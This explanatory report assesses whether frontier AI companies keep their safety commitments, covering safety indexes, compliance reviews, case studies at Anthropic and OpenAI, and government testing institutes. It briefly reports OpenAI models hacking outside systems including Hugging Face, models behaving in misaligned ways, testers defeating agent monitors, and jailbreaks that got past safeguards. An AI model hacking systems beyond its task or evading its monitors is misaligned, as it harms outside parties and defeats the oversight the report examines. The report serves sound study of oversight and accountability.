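The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published four editions of its index. The latest, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

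Seven outside experts then assigned letter grades in the areas they knew best and could weight the indicators however they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area scores, counting an A as 4 points and an F as zero.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | Signed, published |
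| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | Signed, published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | Signed, published |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | Signed, published |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | Did not sign |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | Signed, published |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | Signed, not published |

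The experts gave no company more than a D+ for "existential safety", which refers to a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The Future of Life Institute also reports in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

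Almost no company had obtained an independent review of its safety evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their external testers. OpenAI disclosed that it had been using a model widely inside the company for some time before outsiders finished testing it. That is a serious gap if much of the danger comes from AI systems working inside the company that built them.

The grades are an imperfect measure of whether companies kept their promises, because a company can lose marks for failing to do something it never promised. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an institute-backed call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns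 about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That might explain some of Mistral's low scores on safety benchmarks, but not why the company hasn't published the framework it promised.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and a different panel could easily have changed its score by that much. Large differences are more informative, because the experts graded against fixed standards and the companies at the bottom had often disclosed almost nothing.

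Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, though he has an incentive to say so. The companies initially had little interest in answering the survey, but more than half now do, although xAI stopped this year.

### Did companies keep the cheap promises?

If decoupling is common, companies will probably keep the easy promises and neglect the ones that would change how they work. The White House study provides a rough test of this, because several of the commitments it examines combine an easy step with a harder one on the same subject.

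| Subject | Easier step | Companies credited, of 16 | Harder step | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Public reporting | Describe what the model can do | 16 | Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Societal risks | Do some AI safety research | 12 | Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
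| Red-teaming | Have outsiders test the model | 8 | Test for every risk the pledge names | 2 |

On average, 13 of the 16 companies took the easier step and about three took the harder one. All 16 got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All of them also described their models' abilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them.

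The pattern fits the prediction, but which steps count as easy or hard is a judgment, and making it after seeing the scores can make the pattern look neater than it is. Other indicators fit less well. Helping citizens understand AI should be easy, but no company got credit for it. Watermarking takes real engineering work, but the eight companies that make audio and images did it fairly consistently. Six of them help run the industry body that sets the technical standard, so having an agreed standard may matter as much as how hard the step is.

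The study also can't detect decoupling directly, because a company that wrote excellent policies and ignored all of them would have scored close to 100%. The low scores on the harder steps show that many companies hadn't even produced the documents.

The index comes closer to a direct test in its grades for whistleblowing, because the experts could compare a company's policy with reports of how it had treated employees. They concluded that the treatment did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. The clearest case was Meta, which had a reasonable written policy but had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging it. A whistleblowing policy is easy to write, but following it can harm the company, so one would expect this kind of gap if companies adopted such policies partly for show. However, some of the evidence consists of allegations,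 and cases in which a company treated a whistleblower well are less likely to reach the news.

xAI provides another example. It kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework, if late, but the experts found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to its decisions about releases. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

### What the checklists miss

An audit of public documents can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that doesn't disclose what it does. Suppose one company protects its model weights very well but publishes no details, while another publishes a thorough security policy that its engineers ignore. The White House study would give the first company zero for weight security and the second full marks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same problem in its own work. It can't verify what companies tell it, has to assume that their official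 reports are true, and doesn't grade spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it.

This gives companies a reason to improve their documents first. Publishing those documents can be useful because it lets outsiders notice changes and gives employees something to cite. But a company's grade may rise much faster than its safety. The problem is even worse for studies that grade only the wording of frameworks, such as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

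These audits also can't show that a pledge had any effect, because a company could get a perfect score by doing what it would have done anyway. Nobody has assembled data on AI like the emissions data that King and Lenox used to compare members of the chemical industry's program with non-members.

Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul but never published a framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. In the index's grades for frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D-, and Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F. Signing seems to have made no visible difference for these four companies, but the result is suggestive at most because the sample is so small and the companies work under different laws.

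The cluster of frameworks published around the Paris deadline is better evidence that the Seoul pledge had an effect. A pledge that sets a deadline and calls for a specific document can evidently get large companies to write one, but it's unclear whether these documents changed any decisions about models.

The White House study recommends that future pledges require each company to report on its actions, perhaps six months after signing, and to say whether it did anything differently because of the pledge. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate, but an outsider with access to internal records could check a specific claim, such as that a commitment delayed a release from May to July.

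### How a third-party compliance review would work

In a third-party compliance review, an independent organization with access to a company's internal records assesses whether the company follows its own framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. A company that follows a weak framework could pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

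The reviewer would first turn the framework into specific controls that can be checked individually. Anthropic's current policy, for example, requires the company to share its full risk report with at least 200 employees. A reviewer could ask for the distribution list, count the names and perhaps interview a few recipients. The same policy recommends a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. The reviewer could confirm that a document making such an argument exists and that the right people approved it, but whether the argument is strong is a question of adequacy.

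The evidence could include organization charts, internal reports, interviews with staff, and technical records such as the logs of monitoring systems. Interviews matter because, in other industries, employees have sometimes told auditors about problems they hadn't reported to their managers. People also tend to improve their work when they expect an audit, so an audit could increase compliance before it finds anything.

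Homewood and colleagues suggest that one of the large accounting firms could conduct these audits, preferably with an organization that understands AI, such as METR, which employs one of the paper's authors. Accountants know how to check whether people followed a procedure but may not recognize a poor test of a model's ability to design a weapon. A specialist organization would recognize one, but its access and income might depend on the few companies it audits.

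| | Minimal review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Documents on how the company governs itself | Internal reports, interviews and technical records as well |
| Method | Compare practice with the framework as written | Check a detailed list of controls |
| Published result | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| If the company isn't complying | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
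| Frequency | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

Reviews carry risks because reviewers learn about a company's security and could leak or misuse this knowledge. The paper mentions an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce this danger by tracking which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive ones in supervised rooms. Reviews also take time from managers and safety staff, which is a heavier burden for a small developer than for Google.

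By May 2025, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had committed to having their compliance reviewed. OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls, which are only one part of a framework. Neither Anthropic nor G42 appears to have published the results of a full compliance review.

The outside reviews that Anthropic did allow in 2026 assessed the quality of particular arguments and safeguards, but didn't establish whether the company had followed all of its own rules. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and the part of its February risk report on automated research. A METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several new vulnerabilities. Testing the monitoring systems this way is more useful than confirming that they exist.

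Compliance reviews could also lead companies to make weaker promises. A company that expects someone to check every clause has a reason to replace "we will" with "we aim to". Regular reviews of whether the promises are adequate would reduce this incentive, because reviewers could object to the softer wording.

Even a minimal review might reassure officials and customers, although a company that was breaking its own rules could carry on as before.

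## Cases in which a commitment met a costly decision

Until companies publish full compliance reviews, the best evidence that promises change decisions comes from cases in which keeping a promise required a large sacrifice. Enough is public to examine five such cases between May 2025 and November 2026. Three involve Anthropic and two involve OpenAI, so they are poor evidence about the other companies with safety frameworks.

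### Judging what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its commitment, but the details of a decision can narrow the possibilities. The useful details are what the text required at the time, what the company did, what it gave up, and what else could have led it to the same choice. A commitment probably mattered if the company took the step the text calls for, soon after the event meant to trigger it, and had not already been taking that step. If the company acted before the trigger, or went well beyond the text, something else probably influenced the decision too.

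A pause in training can be expensive and still be weak evidence that a safety commitment restrains a company, if the company would probably have paused without it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's framework restrains it, and the company then pauses training after a serious accident. To use invented numbers, a restrained company might pause 90% of the time after such an accident, and an unrestrained one might do so 70% of the time, to fix the fault and calm its customers. The observer should then raise the chance that the framework restrains the company to only about 56% (0.9 ÷ 1.6). If the company had paused with no accident, no law in prospect and a rival about to release a model, the two figures might be 60% and 10%, and the chance would rise to about 86% (0.6 ÷ 0.7).

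A commitment also usually accounts for only part of a delay. If a company waits eight weeks for a security project and would have waited five without the commitment, the commitment added three weeks.

These cases are also subject to selection bias. Four of the five came from the companies' own announcements or filings, and companies are more likely to announce restraint than ignored warnings. The fifth came from a newspaper, and newspapers are more likely to report ignored warnings.

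### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required the company to treat a new model as having crossed the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons unless it could show that the model was safely below that threshold. Such a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before release, which meant filters against weapons advice and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with both on 22 May 2025. Anthropic said this was a precaution, because it had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out.

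The filters use computing power and block some harmless requests, and Karnofsky describes how much work they required from engineers and sales staff who had other priorities. Anthropic has not published a total cost. Outsiders also don't know whether the safeguards delayed the release, because Anthropic had not announced a planned date.

Anthropic had reasons to build weapons filters apart from its policy. The first developer whose chatbot helped someone commit a biological attack would suffer severely for it. OpenAI took similar steps in June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The two companies may have acted because of their frameworks or because they faced the same danger.

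Still, the commitment probably did bind Anthropic on the filters. Anthropic closely followed its policy, applying the measures described there to the model whose test results were no longer reassuring. No accident had prompted it to act, and no American law required the filters. Karnofsky, who credited the commitment with getting them built, worked at Anthropic and so is not a neutral witness. But in the same essay he acknowledges pressure to find that models were not dangerous, which an advertisement would have left out.

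The evidence on security points the other way. According to Anthropic's published version history, version 2.2, which widened the exemption for insiders, took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to defend against more kinds of insider by 22 May, delay the release, or breach its commitment.

Anthropic's reason for the change, that misuse through the filters was the main danger, applied equally in January and in May. A company that comfortably met the old standard would have had little need to revise it the week before a launch. Anthropic may simply have noticed an ambiguity while checking its compliance. But if it was not going to meet the old standard in time, it weakened the commitment when keeping it would have delayed the model.

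### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework's instruction to halt development applies at this level.

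On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of testing, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. The next day it announced the finding and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. It concluded 25 days later that the model met the threshold. Acting before it reached that conclusion was the cautious choice, since OpenAI could have kept testing and said nothing until September.

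OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The company was therefore responding to both the break-in and Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives enough detail to tell which of the two prompted some of the measures.

| Measure | Timing | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models stop running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident; OpenAI then restored the work piece by piece | The incident |
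| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Mainly the incident, though OpenAI cites both |
| Pause in Astra work that doesn't meet the new security controls | From 7 August; a significant amount still paused on 18 August | The framework |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including outside training and tests | From 7 August | The framework |
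| Largest planned reinforcement learning run stays on hold | Still on hold on 18 August | A wish for more evidence of alignment, beyond what the framework requires |

OpenAI explained the slowdown in several ways. In August, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). By September, it was saying that it had paused some training in response to the incident and that the evidence about Astra had triggered further security restrictions (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said no single event had been decisive. He pointed to accumulating research findings, some of which showed models behaving in misaligned ways while their abilities grew faster than expected (杨, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*).

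A general slowdown was under way at OpenAI before the framework called for any action. On 5 August, a day before the finding on Astra, OpenAI's Michael Dalton told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The change on 7 August affected only one model, which became subject to stricter rules than related models.

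Political pressure is another possible cause. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, records that American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill at the time, and TechSpot asked how far a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the decision. Such pressure could explain a public show of caution, but it explains less well why OpenAI prescribed extra monitoring only for Astra, in the terms of a document it had written long before.

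The framework had a limited effect on Astra. OpenAI specified its new controls when it announced the pause, so work that already met them could continue. It moved safety and alignment work into the approved environments first. Other research and product development continued. In mid-August, by OpenAI's measure, AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organization.

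OpenAI said the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The incident would have caused that expense even without a framework. The monitoring is more relevant, and it uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it watches. However, most of it applies to all of OpenAI's models at or above a certain level of ability, so only the extra monitoring for Astra can be attributed to the framework.

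The length of the slowdown is also unclear. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when it began. In August, the company's executives would not estimate how long the new procedures would delay their work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the company said it would eventually release Astra but did not give a date. By 18 November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market and ranked second by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The public therefore waited less than 15 weeks from the first announcement, and some of that wait would have happened anyway, because OpenAI had not finished the model when it found the problem.

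### Warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Basu, the story appeared while Altman was on stage presenting a new personal assistant. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports.

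OpenAI's reply and the newspaper's report can both be true. The August slowdown is good evidence that OpenAI will stop some work after its models have attacked another company. The report concerns what OpenAI did when the danger was still a prediction, which is when safety frameworks are meant to make companies act.

It is much less clear that anyone broke a commitment. One of the models in the July incident was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at the "High" level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards only before release, so warnings about internal tests might have concerned something the framework left to management. The framework also lets leadership reject the safety group's advice, so leadership could have overruled even a formal warning without breaking the rules.

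Consistent with this reading, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the company underestimated the models' ability and did not apply tools to that evaluation that could have detected what the models were trying to do. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Extending the monitoring earlier would have used computing power that researchers wanted, so the executives may have refused for an ordinary commercial reason. They may also have had to choose among several warnings and picked the wrong ones, a mistake that looks worse in hindsight.

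Settling the question would require the text and dates of the warnings, the actions they called for, and evidence of whether the safety group ever considered them. Robinson's resignation adds some weight because he was in charge of the documents that outsiders rely on. But a judgment about a company's culture doesn't identify a particular promise that the company failed to keep.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

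Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research when it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline is the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under double, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall speedup was more than double.

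By then, METR had a team working inside Anthropic. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, was there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

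The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. On an index that combines many test scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

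METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable safety reason, but a company protecting its trade secrets would want the same redactions.

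Cotra explains that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research. A model's progress is the product of growth in computing power and growth in the efficiency of training methods. In Anthropic's example, each normally triples in a year, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still only triples, methods must become 27 times as efficient, which is normally three years' worth of improvement. Cotra assumes that ideas and the computing power to test them matter equally. With no extra computing power for experiments, making methods improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much research labor. Because later discoveries are harder to make, she raises her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times from internal models.

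A few days before METR published its estimate on 5 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner records that on 10 November Anthropic told them it had met the threshold.

The uncertainty gave Anthropic considerable discretion over when to declare the threshold met. A factor of two is well within METR's confidence interval, so the company could have defended declaring it in August or waiting until the new year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. The late declaration therefore probably did little direct harm, but it meant the duties attached to the threshold started later than they might have.

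Anthropic had two other reasons to make a declaration in November. A company selling shares can be sued for leaving something important out of its prospectus, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. METR had also just published figures that would have made an outright denial look odd. Either reason could have led Anthropic to put the same sentence in the filing without any commitment to monitor the threshold, although without the policy there would have been no threshold to declare.

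Crossing the threshold required security research, logging, alignment tests and reporting under the policy, but not a pause. These duties are burdensome, but a company in Anthropic's position would probably want to do much of the work anyway. The policy Anthropic replaced in February might have been far more burdensome, because its next level of safeguards seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought unachievable without a pause or something close to one. Anthropic had already removed the commitment to pause when it reported the kind of acceleration it had long worried about.

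### A delay that no clause required

Twenty days after that filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then.

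Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that customers could still use all of the company's existing models.

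None of Anthropic's published promises seems to have required the delay. Its policy requires it to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close competitors are careful, and Amodei did not say that either condition applied. He called the steps voluntary and unilateral. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph on the delay, which attributes it to a "higher standard of alignment and security" that the company had recently decided to require.

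The threshold may still have influenced the delay, since meeting it obliged Anthropic to do more security research and the delay gives it time for security work. But the policy did not require training to wait for that research, so management was free to decide either way.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested, less generously, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend its computing power on the later stages of training, so a gap before the next pretraining run was coming anyway. Zinner's dates make this worth considering, since the system card for Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was only three weeks old. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. A third noted that the new Congress takes its seats in January, and Amodei's essay was largely a proposal for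 a law.

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. It had already raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and its shares rose on news of the delay. This weakens the case that the delay was a painful sacrifice, though management could not have been sure in advance how investors would react. Looking at the company's wider record, Mowshowitz says it sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

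It is easier to test whether Anthropic follows the new steps than whether it took them in response to old commitments. If its next frontier model is ready during a close race, an auditor should be able to check the company's logs to see whether researchers waited 14 days to use it. But Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and Amodei called the wait an experiment, so the company could change the rule without breaking a firm promise.

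### The delays beside the pace of progress

METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how much progress is lost in a six-week delay. At twice the old pace, Anthropic makes 104 weeks' worth of progress in a year, measured at the old pace. If all of its research had stopped for six weeks, it would have made 92 weeks' worth in the remaining 46, so its average for the year would still have been 1.77 times the old pace. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the average would have been 1.24 times. A six-week stop would have brought the company back to its former speed only under the most pessimistic reading of the data, an acceleration of 1.1.

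Anthropic did not stop its research during the six-week pretraining delay, so its researchers can use the time to find better methods, test them on a smaller scale, and apply what they learn to the January run. The delay therefore pushes back dangerous abilities by less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used his group's forecasting model to estimate a median setback of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

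Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up. He estimates that applying the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With every new model, the wait again slows the process that METR found was driving the acceleration. These figures all come from one group's model of future events and have wide ranges. The comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than the estimated number of days.

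Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic persuaded its rivals to slow down at the same time, so each took some competitive risk by slowing down. After OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by Artificial Analysis' count. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both ranked above Gemini 4 Neon in November, so OpenAI remained among the leaders despite its pause.

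### Which decisions the commitments explain

| Decision | Verdict | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons filters for Claude Opus 4 | Binding | Anthropic had commercial reasons to build some filters anyway |
| Security standard for Claude Opus 4 | Discretion | Anthropic may have met the old wording already |
| OpenAI's extra restrictions on Astra | Binding, with a modest effect | Political pressure was high |
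| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Cannot be decided | The July incident could explain all of it |
| OpenAI's handling of internal warnings | Cannot be decided | The warnings are not public |
| Anthropic's declaration that it met its research threshold | Discretion over timing; the duties that follow are untested | Share sale and METR's report both favored disclosure |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, release pause and 14-day wait | Discretion | The threshold may have influenced the decision |

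When a commitment did constrain a company, the company could comply without stopping. Anthropic added filters and released its model, while OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments and continued the work that qualified. No company in these cases obeyed a rule that required it to stop outright while a rival continued. Anthropic had such a rule but removed it before declaring the research threshold met, and OpenAI's rule allows work to resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards.

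No promise required Anthropic's six-week delay, the longest publicly stated. Managers who care about safety may restrain a company more than the documents they sign, at least while the company can withstand the delay. That is some comfort to people who trust the managers, but everyone else has less to rely on, because a company can end a delay it never promised without breaking its word.

Embedded evaluators could make the next case easier to judge by recording the planned start of each large training run before anyone proposes a delay, along with the reasons staff give at the time. Outsiders could then compare the plan with what happened. For the January run, the most useful record would be the schedule as it stood in October.

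## What government institutes and summits have added

Government testers have examined unreleased frontier models since 2024, longer than any embedded evaluator has. They don't compete with the companies, and they can ask intelligence agencies what a real attacker would need. But in Britain and the United States, no law entitles them to see a model before release, so each test depends on an invitation from the company that built it.

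### How a test works

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Leading developers have let Britain's AISI test their models on the same voluntary basis (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The company decides which version the testers get, whether its safeguards are on, and how many days they have before launch.

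That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it problems in biology, hacking and software engineering, compared its results with those of older models, and tried to get past its safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their findings four weeks later and warned that their time and resources had been limited. The American testers had defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks.

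The finding had no visible effect on the release. That may have been reasonable, since Anthropic had judged that the model wasn't capable enough to need strong protection. But neither institute could have acted on a different judgment. AISI said in early 2024 that it offers a secondary check, is not a regulator, and doesn't certify models as safe.

AISI also publishes only part of what it learns. In May 2024 it reported that five models, identified only by color names such as Red and Purple, were all vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it did not name their developers. Developers will probably show more to testers who keep their secrets, so AISI needs some of this confidentiality to get access. But the confidentiality also spares individual companies embarrassment that might have pushed them to improve.

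### Findings that companies acted on

The best evidence that these tests restrain anyone is that companies have fixed flaws the testers found. In July 2025, OpenAI gave the US institute early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that September that the testers had found two new security flaws. A skilled attacker could have combined them with a trick on the agent itself to take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

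Anthropic described a larger change the same month. It had given both institutes several versions of the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any forbidden request. It disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic wrote that this led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

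Both accounts come from the companies, which choose what to disclose. They are still better evidence than most of what companies publish about themselves, because each company had already tested its own product and missed the problem. A paid hacker might eventually have found the same flaws, but the testing agreements at least let friendly experts find them sooner.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The companies' filters had improved a great deal, but the experts still found such jailbreaks in every system they tested. It is not known how much of the improvement came from AISI's own attacks.

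No institute or company appears to have published a case in which an institute's test findings delayed a launch. But a company might well keep quiet about such a case, and so might an institute that wants to be invited to test future models.

### Tests as reassurance

Companies have been more willing to mention that a test took place. When Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that AISI had tested the model before release and shared the results with the American institute. The company presented this as part of its commitment to safety and transparency but did not report what the testers found.

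Responding to a complaint from 60 British parliamentarians about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told TIME in August 2025 that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by AISI. TIME also reported that Google had given AISI the model only after releasing it to the public. Readers who saw only Google's statement would naturally have assumed that government experts had examined the model before its release.

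Neither company said anything false. AISI's statement that it does not certify models is a sensible precaution against this use of its name, but few customers have read it. The institutes could do more by publishing a short standard notice after each test, giving the date they received the model, how many days they had to test it, which safeguards were on, and what the company changed afterwards.

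### New names and narrower missions

In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. It also dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit, leaving weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services, making the government a partner of a company whose products its experts test.

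The American change in June used stronger language. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that standards would no longer limit innovators. The new CAISI would be industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, study foreign AI systems, and guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Within months it published a critical evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

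That last duty is odd for a tester because it gives CAISI a stake in showing that voluntary arrangements are enough. But the daily work seems to have changed less than the mission statement. CAISI's testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent about a month after the renaming, and both institutes kept working on hacking and biology, which the frameworks also treat as the main dangers. More work was lost on subjects like bias, where a company's harm to the public is less likely to look like an attack.

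### The 30-day window

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on early access created a second American route for testing, centered on the National Security Agency (NSA). *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

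Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, using classified benchmarks and consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer may give federal testers access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

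Suppose a company plans to release a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everybody on 1 April. It could give the government access on 30 January and keep both dates. If the testers found something alarming on 27 February, they could tell the company, but the order gives them no power to reject the model or require changes. If they needed two more weeks, the company would not have to wait.

Companies still have reasons to take part. Tech Times points out that cooperation could make a company more credible with banks, hospitals and defense contractors, so the order offers a way to win customers' acceptance, much as a license would. Skadden expects in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the framework could also become the basis for stronger federal oversight. Lawyers who advise AI developers have some interest in predicting this, but the order does set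 up benchmarks, secure channels and staff that a later law could use.

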